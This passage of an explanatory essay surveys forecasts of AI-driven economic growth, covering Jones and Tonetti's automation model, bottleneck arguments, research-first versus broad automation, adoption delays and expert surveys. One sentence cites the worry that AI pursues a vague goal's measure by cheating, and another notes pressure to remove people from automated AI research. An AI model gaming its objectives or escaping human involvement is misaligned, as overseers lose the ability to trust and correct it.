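Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The products of tasks already automated would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvement in those machines would then have added almost nothing to growth. Stopping automation in 1987 would have removed at least 57 percent of TFP growth up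 to 2017 in car manufacturing, 50 percent in retail and software, and 20 percent in computers.

If this is right, the history of automation supports both sides. AI would add little to growth if it only kept getting better at programming, but it could add a great deal if it kept moving into new kinds of work.

### How reliable the chatbot's numbers are

In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti warned that their use of ChatGPT was the "weak link" in their results. In the March version, they checked what happens if machines took over tasks at half the speed ChatGPT estimated. Baseline growth was then 1.1 percent a year instead of −0.1 percent, enough to account for almost all TFP growth. Machines need to have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, so the main historical finding nearly disappears.

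An error of that size is possible. The measure gives every task equal weight, so the result depends on how finely the chatbot divides the work. If the chatbot listed "management" as ten tasks instead of one, the measured share of tasks done by machines would fall. There are few records of what fraction of a typical retailer's tasks machines did in 1957, so some of the answers must be closer to guesses than measurements.

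The accounting also requires that the tasks machines take over next take, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at long calculations, so machines took over the calculations first. This defence is reasonable for past automation. Their results also vary with σ: stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 57 percent of TFP growth if σ is 0.1, and 134 percent if it is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen.

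### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti use these measurements to build a model in which automation speeds itself up. The economy spends part of its output on research, research improves machines much faster than it improves people, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Ideas get harder to find at a rate that puts the returns to research effort at one-third. People improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure the economists chose by judgement.

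One simulation continues the pattern of American business since 1950. The other assumes the whole economy behaves as the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
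| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not this century | around 2060 |

In the first simulation, growth accelerates for decades, but so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the second, growth explodes unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The difference comes down to a single number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is roughly

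Φ = (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth.

If Φ is above one, the feedback between automation and ideas makes growth accelerate without limit. Output initially grows by 3 percent a year, including population growth, so Φ is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1, in the first simulation and (0.5 + 4 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 2, in the second. The exact value for the first is 0.95, so growth in that simulation eventually approaches 19 percent a year instead of accelerating without limit.

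The first economy is therefore very close to the threshold. By the rough formula, it would cross if machines took over about 1.8 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7. Crossing would make little difference to anyone alive now, because growth that close to the threshold accelerates extremely slowly. Even with Φ at 2, the explosion takes about 40 years, because some human tasks remain essential until the end.

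Both simulations start in 2020. The second begins with growth of 4.2 percent a year, twice the historical trend, so it assumes that growth had already sped up by then. If growth reached that rate in 2030 instead, the same path would lead to infinite income around 2070.

The numbers have changed as the authors have revised the model. In the January version, growth reached at least 5 percent within 75 years in every scenario. Charles Jones's slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show nearly the same results as the March paper for the first simulation, but in the second, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of nearly 10. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports the same 13 percent from the version available in July, which used an elasticity of 0.2. The dates in the second simulation are only illustrations, but the first simulation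 has started slowly in every version.

### How fast AI would have to take over new tasks

In the version of Davidson and colleagues' model with bottlenecks, each additional AI worker raises output by less than the one before, because work that only people can do becomes scarcer relative to the work AI does. Growth stays explosive only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this.

Aghion and colleagues' equation for the race between automation and falling prices gives an idea of the speed required. Applied to AI workers, it implies that AI's share of income stays constant only if

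tasks AI does ÷ tasks people do

grows in proportion to

(AI workers ÷ human workers)^(1−σ).

If AI's share stays constant, the feedback loops keep their strength. The table shows what this requires if AI starts with half of all tasks.

| Growth in AI workers per human worker | Share of tasks AI must then do, σ = 0.5 | Share of tasks AI must then do, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 76% | 83% |
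| 100-fold | 91% | 96% |
| 1,000-fold | 97% | 99% |

The world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the number of AI workers grew that fast, the ratio of AI tasks to human tasks would have to double every year at a σ of 0.5, and nearly triple at a σ of 0.3. By the chatbot's estimates, the ratio of machine tasks to human tasks has grown by only about 3 percent a year since 1950.

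But history is a poor guide here because the supply of machines also grew slowly. In AI research, current trends may be fast enough, since at the pace Tadepalli inferred from time horizons, AI would take over research tasks far faster than the table requires. That estimate provides no evidence about plumbing or nursing.

If AI's share starts well above the level needed for explosive growth, it can fall for some time before the loops become too weak. But infinite output would require the human share of tasks to shrink to zero, because any fixed human share would cap output per person. Jones and Tonetti reach the same conclusion, so the two papers differ much less on the mechanism than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on how quickly the last tasks will be automated.

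As other goods get cheaper, the tasks that only people can do become more valuable, and so does a machine that can do them. This is a reason to expect attention to shift to the slowest tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at a task as they collect data from doing it. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, firms direct more of their capital to the tasks where data is scarce, and automation spreads fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect on capital's share of income. So slow tasks need not keep falling further behind, but the model can't be used to predict how long they will take to automate, because that depends on how hard they are to learn.

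### Whether AI breaks with the historical pattern

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Many AI researchers accept that slow tasks could limit growth, but they expect AI to learn those tasks too.

A blogger at Bayesian Investor who heard Charles Jones present the model argues that automating each new task used to require inventing another machine, but that about a decade ago AI systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will be more productive than people at whichever tasks growth requires, and that the economy will grow by at least 30 percent a year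 by 2040.

On this view, how easily one task can substitute for another stops mattering once machines can do all the work. If robots can do electricians' work, an economy short of electricians can build more robots instead of waiting for people to train. This holds in Jones and Tonetti's own model, where growth explodes once machines do everything. Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to replace human labour as the main bottleneck.

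The forecast therefore depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. People did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, by the chatbot's estimate. That share would take about 110 years to fall to 3 percent at the historical pace, and about 45 even at the computer industry's pace. For it to reach 3 percent in ten years, machines would have to take over 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate.

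Bayesian Investor bases the case for such a jump mostly on the rapid growth in time horizons, and expects that growth to extend to physical work. That is a large step from METR's software tasks. The post also argues that robots now learn well enough for general work and mainly need more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware engineering. Even if that is right, ordinary engineering can be slow. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

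The strongest point in the reply is that past automation rates come from machines that could not learn. Those rates are a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but a system able to learn most jobs could push automation well above them within a few years, and forecasters would have seen no sign of this in seventy years of data.

### If a few tasks stay human for ever

Jones and Tonetti also consider three ways automation could end. In one, machines reach a point where they do every task. In their baseline, every task can eventually be automated, but the last ones take so long that the share done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the third, people always do 3 percent of tasks.

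If AI continues past patterns, it will be impossible to tell for the next 75 years whether 3 percent of tasks will stay permanently human or none will. After that, growth keeps rising if there are no such tasks. If 3 percent of tasks stay human, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at what they do, and nearly all income goes to labour. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060 with no permanently human tasks, but not if 3 percent remain.

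Even if 3 percent of tasks always need people, the limit on output is loose. In the model, people whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks, so more of those get done. With σ at 0.3 and the paper's figures for 2023, output per person could rise about 18-fold if machines did 97 percent of tasks at no cost and everyone worked on the other 3 percent. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would take 11 years to reach that level. Permanently human tasks would therefore keep output finite but still allow a decade of explosive growth of 30 percent a year.

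It is also uncertain whether any essential task will stay human for ever. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates two reasons why people might keep doing physical work. If computing power is limited, people may keep a task because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep only essential tasks that no amount of computing could automate. That second condition is very hard to meet. Most tasks that look impossible for machines today belong to the first group, and machines could take them over as costs fall.

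Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that humans might keep doing for at least several decades, including calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sports. Rewiring is difficult for robots, but it doesn't require a human. In sport, and perhaps in care and teaching, customers may want a person however good the machine is, so these are better candidates for the last 3 percent.

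These tasks are also the least likely to slow down research. Laboratories and robot factories need very few kindergarten teachers, but in Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mixture of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers holds back new ideas as much as a shortage of engineers. If the last human tasks were ones that people enjoy for their own sake, machines could keep improving technology and building more machines very quickly. Measured growth might still be slow, as in the economy of cars and lessons, because people would spend most of their money on each other's time.

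## Whether research or ordinary work would bring most of the gain

Even forecasters who expect AI to take over most tasks disagree about which work it would take over first and which would add most to output. Many people at AI companies expect a company to automate AI research first. Millions of automated researchers would then make AI far more capable, and the improved systems would speed up the rest of science and take over other jobs. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls this the view from the Valley. Others think AI will do more for the economy by replacing shop assistants, estate agents and IT staff than by making discoveries.

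The fullest case for ordinary work is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). It accepts that AI used only for research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But it argues that the same AI would add more in other work, and that by the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, companies could already have automated most other jobs.

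### How much past growth came from research

Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year and TFP by about 0.8 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes around 0.2 percentage points of TFP growth to R&D that private firms paid for. For publicly funded R&D, Epoch AI relies on a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that it produced about a quarter of TFP growth, which is another 0.2 points. R&D therefore contributed

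0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 points a year, and 0.4 ÷ 1.9 = 21 percent

of the growth in labour productivity. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, which means that each worker had more machines, buildings and other capital. Epoch AI credits much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

By Epoch AI's figures, capital deepening contributed five times as much to American productivity growth as private R&D did, and spending is split similarly, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital investment and $1 trillion to private R&D.

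The 21 percent is probably too low, because better technology is one reason workers have more capital. Counting that extra capital, as the simple growth model does, multiplies R&D's contribution by 1.5, to 0.6 percentage points of growth a year, or 32 percent. Some of the knowledge that spread between firms must also have come from research. If research produced all TFP growth, its share would be 63 percent. Epoch AI doubts that research produced even most of TFP growth, since TFP varies between countries and periods for many other reasons.

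### What extra AI workers would add

To judge where a new AI worker would be most useful, Epoch AI compares elasticities, because past shares of growth do not show this. A 1 percent increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6 percent. Epoch AI thinks this is around five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in R&D, which would therefore be about 0.12 percent. At these elasticities, doubling the labour supply would raise output by 52 percent, and doubling R&D would raise it by only 9 percent. Bloom and colleagues attribute all TFP growth to research, and their estimates imply an R&D elasticity of about 0.3. Doubling R&D would then raise output by 23 percent, still less than half the gain from doubling labour.

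However, it takes far fewer AI workers to double research labour than to double all labour. Epoch AI estimates that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. It treats this as another reason to automate ordinary work, because far more is spent on it. But if AI workers are scarce at first, the same estimate is a reason to put them in research, where each one makes a larger proportional difference.

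The table applies these elasticities to an economy with 20 times as much ordinary labour as research labour. Output starts at 1, and all the AI workers do the same kind of work.

| AI labour, compared with ordinary human labour | Output if AI does ordinary work | Output if AI does research (elasticity 0.12) | Output if AI does research (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
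| 100% | 1.52 | 1.44 | 2.49 |
| 1,000% | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

With Epoch AI's elasticity for R&D, AI adds more in research than in ordinary work until there is about three-quarters as much AI labour as ordinary human labour. With the higher elasticity, this remains true until there is 18 times as much. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds for a large AI workforce if its low estimate of that elasticity is right, but by its own numbers, society would probably gain most by putting the first AI workers into research.

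The figures for research are somewhat too high, because laboratories and equipment would have to grow along with the number of researchers. They also show the eventual gain, which would take longer to arrive than the gain from ordinary work. An AI that does a company's accounts is useful the same day, but if research effort doubled and otherwise kept growing at its usual 4 percent a year, Bloom and colleagues' values imply that only about half of the gain would arrive within 20 years.

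Research adds more than its small share of spending suggests because everyone can use its results. Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the 2023 review of explosive growth with Ege Erdil, gives an example in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. A hundred people need a hundred computers, but any number of them can use the same rule of calculus. This is a good argument for research, but it doesn't add a separate gain to the table, because estimates of how R&D affects the whole economy already include much of the benefit to other users.

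Companies might do too little research because a firm that invents something captures only part of the benefit, whereas a firm that sells AI bookkeeping is paid for each customer it serves. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to use most of their AI systems outside R&D, even where research would be worth more to society.

### Which jobs AI could take over first

Epoch AI also argues that scientists are hard to replace. It looked at the 14 tasks that O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists for medical scientists, and judged that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone, which included writing, coding and mathematics. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

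Epoch AI then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, also need complex computer use, or need someone to be physically present. Much of the work needed more than reasoning, so an AI that could do all of it would have to operate software, work with people, manage long projects and handle equipment. Epoch AI concludes that such an AI could also do a large share of routine jobs.

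The argument is convincing for medicine but much weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers. A system could automate most of AI research without being able to do physical tasks such as preparing tissue samples or stacking shelves. Another part of the argument, made in early 2025, was that computer use and long projects were obstacles for AI, but AI agents have since improved greatly at both.

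AI research involves more than programming. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides it into more than sixty tasks, including watching training runs for problems and keeping large computer clusters working. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. Tests of AI miss much of this work. A test might have an AI train a small model, which is very different from coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear definition of success.

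An AI that could manage those five projects could probably do many office jobs too, so the time between automating AI research and automating office work might be short. But AI might not need every human skill on the list. For example, researchers write memos to explain results to colleagues, while AI systems might share their findings another way.

### Why AI companies might start with their own research

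AI companies have unusually strong reasons to automate their own research. They know the work well, have detailed records of it and pay very high salaries for it. They don't need a regulator's permission to let an AI choose an experiment, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing power. They can also keep a better training method secret, so they capture more of its value than most inventors do. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which encourages companies to remove people from the process.

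AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same chips. Inference Magazine guessed that AI companies used about 60 percent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and 10 percent for experiments. It argued that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than a person's, a company should run no copies of it and use the chips for experiments. OpenAI evidently finds agents worth running, since by October 2026 its agents were working several times as many hours as its researchers. Even without better ideas, agents can help by writing code and running the experiments that people choose.

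Companies can also sell AI for ordinary work while using it for research. According to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, programmers willing to pay a lot for Claude have driven Anthropic's success. Claude's coding skill also lets it write most of Anthropic's own software. Epoch AI expected AI companies to earn more from ordinary work than from research, but in programming the same product can be used for both.

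The harder question is whether progress in AI research would carry over to other jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that it would in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, noting that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but cannot edit his videos. But AI research has measures of progress that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements on these measures tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, and it turned out to be good at generating images as well.

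Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The resulting systems would learn new work as flexibly as people do and would soon be better than people at everything.

Cindy Wu objects that this skips the hardest step, turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can pursue without cheating. Patel replies that useful measures already exist, and that AI researchers can improve training data without being experts in the fields it covers. In a study that Patel helped fund, better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs did. In the public datasets, most of the improvement came from better filtering and generating artificial text.

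This is good evidence that AI research can improve general abilities, but much of what people know about their jobs is not in any text. A salesperson learns which offers a particular customer will accept by making offers. If AI has to learn such things by doing the work, companies will need to deploy it widely before it becomes good at most jobs, and a research breakthrough cannot replace that experience. If AI could instead learn a new job in a few days, as a capable new employee might, the need for practice would cause much less delay.

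### What an observer would see first

If the gains came first from automated AI research, the first big change would happen inside a few companies. AI would improve faster and faster while most workplaces looked much as before. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, notes that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and calls highly automated AI research a possible source of "major strategic surprise". Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the change to one Bugatti passing at 200 miles per hour and another at 300 a few minutes later, a huge difference to the people inside that a bystander would find harder to judge.

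Forethought points out that this would also undermine rules based on computing power. Most proposals for regulating AI track chips or require safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. If better software let the same chips do far more, those thresholds would soon be out of date. Governments would need to follow companies' research and test the strongest models the companies use internally.

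If AI automated ordinary work first, the change would be easy to see. Epoch AI expects AI to spread across many industries and displace large numbers of workers well before science and technology speed up dramatically. Investment and output would rise as companies bought more computing power and gave AI more tasks. Inference Magazine, which expected this kind of change, estimated that automating cognitive work would add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth, probably towards the lower end.

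On this view, the idea of an intelligence explosion is misleading. In Patel's 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu said it was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) likewise argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, although it agrees that AI has affected software engineering and AI research first.

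By late 2026, the clearest signs of acceleration had come from inside AI companies. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, based partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reported. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, reports that shortly before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens within the leading companies, ETV Bharat reported.

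These signs fit the research-first view better than the order Epoch AI predicted, though not conclusively. People still direct the research, so nobody has yet seen whether full automation of AI research would come before or after automation of most office work. Hyperdimensional notes that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's progress to even faster growth in spending on computing power. That would fit Epoch AI's expectation that AI would improve mainly because companies built more computing infrastructure, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

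The boom in data centres is weak evidence for either view, since companies need chips both to automate research and to sell AI to everyone else. Heavy investment in robots, or large job losses in many industries at once, would be stronger evidence that most of the gain was coming from automating ordinary work.

Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch AI's case for ordinary work, now considers the research route more plausible. In the 2025 interview, Erdil and Besiroglu expected transformative AI only after 2045 and considered an intelligence explosion implausible. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a large acceleration from software alone within three years at 10 to 20 percent and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, put the chance of such an acceleration above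 50 percent.

Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. The games would test the general learning ability that Patel expects from automated research, but how AI learned to beat them would matter as much as whether it could. Research could soon transform the rest of the economy if new models could learn unfamiliar games and office jobs within days. But if each new kind of work still took months of practice with customers, automation would spread one job at a time, even if AI research itself sped up enormously.

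## How quickly inventions reach output, and what forecasts and statistics show

An AI that could learn any office job in days would add nothing to output until firms put it to work. An insurer using it would have to connect it to company records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and reorganise, because processing a claim in one minute saves little time if the claim then waits a week for a manager's signature. Regulators would have to allow the new way of working, and physical work would need new factories, power plants and robots.

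The time these steps take can matter as much as the invention. Suppose AI makes the economy 50% larger once everyone uses it. If it spreads evenly over 40 years, it adds 1 percentage point to annual growth, compared with 4 points over ten years and more than 8 over five.

### How long electricity and computers took

Thomas Edison's first commercial power station in New York opened in 1882. According to a 1990 study by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery around 1900, and about half by 1920. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order the work was done. Productivity growth in manufacturing surged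 only in the 1920s, some 40 years after the power station opened.

Computers took less time to show up in productivity statistics, but still decades. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Annual American TFP growth rose in the late 1990s, by about 0.6 percentage points according to Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, and slowed again about a decade later.

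Long delays between invention and adoption are common. In a 2010 paper, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. That average includes poor countries, which usually adopt late. Newer technologies also spread faster than older ones, which is a reason to expect a shorter delay for AI.

Adoption can be sudden in a single industry even when it is slow across the economy. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites studies of electrification and computerised machines to argue that a technology does little for an industry until it becomes worth buying, and that productivity then rises quickly for a short time. On this view, growth in the whole economy depends on how many industries reach that point at about the same time. AI could improve rapidly for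 years with little effect on growth, then raise it sharply if it became worth buying in many industries at once.

### Delays that AI could shorten

AI needs much less preparation than electricity did. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares AI to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because people already had computers and telephone lines. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, and most office work had moved from paper to computers. An accounting firm can therefore start using AI without rebuilding its office. According to the post, some of these advantages will probably run out as AI uses up the existing spare capacity.

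AI could also do part of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's old systems. In a podcast about AI in 2040, researchers at Epoch AI said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people expected did not seem to exist. Their claim is more convincing for access to AI than for the gains from it. Many factories had electric motors long before their owners changed the layout, and an office can likewise give everyone an AI assistant and still keep its old procedures.

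However, better AI does not make other people decide faster. In a World Economic Forum survey reported in ANI's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026), 97 percent of chief economists expected AI adoption to increase within a year, but 79 percent expected data centres to face significant pushback from local communities.

Physical work would take longest to change, because somebody has to build the machines. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier. That number could grow much faster if robots built the factories that make them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that robot factories run by AI could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. The table shows how long it would take to reach 350 million robots, or one for every ten workers in the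 world.

| Growth in the number of robots | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach 350 million |
|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | Industrial robots in 2024 | 50 |
| 32% a year | MacAskill and Moorhouse's self-building factories | 16 |
| 100% a year | Forethought's estimate | 6 |

Neither of the faster rates can begin until robots can do general physical work, and most of today's industrial robots only repeat a few movements. If robot production doubles every year, suppliers must also double the copper, chips and electricity they provide for it, but a new copper mine can take more than ten years to open. Robot production might grow quickly while spare materials lasted, then only as fast as the slowest essential supplier could expand, unless AI found substitutes or faster ways to mine.

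### A survey of economists and AI specialists

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked how these delays would affect growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

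Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but firms did not have to be using it.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
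- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance on average, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving slow progress 45 percent and rapid progress 13 percent, while the public gave rapid progress 18 percent. AI specialists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 62 percent, almost the same as the economists' 61, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

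The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in American output.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

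Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises the other two scenarios. Slow progress would add essentially nothing to growth, and moderate progress would add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points over the next five years.

The 3.5 percent annual growth that the economists expected would still be a large change. It would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent would, and the United States last averaged more than 3.5 percent over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 to 55 percent in this scenario. If output fell in proportion, this alone would lower annual growth by half a percentage point, so they expected output per worker to grow considerably faster than before. They were very uncertain, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for annual growth in the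 late 2040s.

Even so, 3.5 percent is far below what most growth models imply for an economy where machines can do most research and most physical work as cheaply as people. Economists explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades it took for earlier inventions to produce economic gains, and to the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some also mentioned ageing populations and trade wars.

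Construction times and slow adoption are good reasons to expect little extra growth before 2030. They are much weaker reasons to expect little in the late 2040s, more than 15 years after such machines would have become available. Growth would stay at 3.5 percent for that long only if something more lasting held it back, such as strict regulation or essential tasks that only people can do.

The study found that disagreement about the economic effects of AI explained far more of the variation in forecasts than disagreement about its capabilities. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study as finding that differences between the AI capability scenarios account for only 5.2 percent of the variance. Telling every forecaster how capable AI would be in 2030 would therefore remove only about a twentieth of the uncertainty.

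A rough calculation shows why the figure is so low. The economists' combined forecast for 2030 has an 80 percent range of 0.7 to 4.6 percent growth, which for a bell-shaped distribution means a variance of about 2.2. Rapid progress has a 14 percent chance and would raise growth by about 0.9 points compared with the other scenarios. Not knowing whether it will happen therefore contributes

0.14 × 0.86 × 0.9² ≈ 0.1,

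or a little under 5 percent of the total. The share is small because economists consider rapid progress unlikely and expect it to change growth only slightly. For somebody who thought it would bring growth of 30 percent a year, almost all of the uncertainty would be about whether it happens. The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10 percent when they combined the distributions, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. This is sensible statistics, but it removes most of the difference between fast growth and explosive growth.

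Only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little, but the researchers could not correct for any difference in how much respondents and non-respondents already cared about AI.

The survey closed in February 2026, and its scenarios already look dated. The 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November is well beyond the one-day jobs in the slow scenario, although freelance work is messier than METR's tasks. Robots have improved much less. Progress by 2030 may therefore match the rapid scenario in software and the slow scenario in housework, a combination for which the survey has no separate growth forecast.

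### Low estimates from 2024

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The method multiplies the share of all work that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on that work. Acemoglu put the first at 4.6 percent and the second at 14.4 percent, so the total gain was

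0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or about two-thirds of 1 percent in a decade. Acemoglu thought that most of the tasks AI could help with were of low value or that AI could not yet do them reliably.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a much larger gain in the same year, of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI and how many tasks it can profitably take over. Karger and colleagues note that Aghion and Bunel expected these gains to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas. An OECD team that allowed for industries where AI does little estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points.

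The methods differ less than their results. If AI halved the cost of a third of all work, Acemoglu's multiplication would give a gain of 17 percent, or about 1.5 points a year for a decade. His low figure was a reasonable estimate for the AI systems of 2023 spreading slowly through a small part of the economy. It is of little use for predicting the effects of systems that can do most research, and the calculation leaves out any effect of AI on the rate of invention.

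Economists in more recent surveys are optimistic about AI, but their answers are vague about the size of the gains. In October 2026 the Financial Times asked 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States about the next decade. Exame's *IA pode impulsionar economias do G20 além de EUA e China* (2026) reports that 54 percent expected many or almost all G20 countries to gain significantly from AI, and that most did not expect a large or lasting rise in unemployment. An economist who expected half a percentage point of extra growth and one who expected ten points could both have predicted significant gains.

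Even half a point would be significant because productivity growth has been so weak. Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, a Spanish version of the Financial Times article, gives the World Bank's global figures: 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s, 1.1 percent in the 2010s and, unless technology changes significantly, an expected 0.8 percent this decade.

### Forecasts from people close to AI

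Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel also expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought this was probably most of a decade away.

AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel argues that the persistence and ability to connect existing ideas that made this possible are even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change improves training, and they can use a method that nobody understands. Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than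 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

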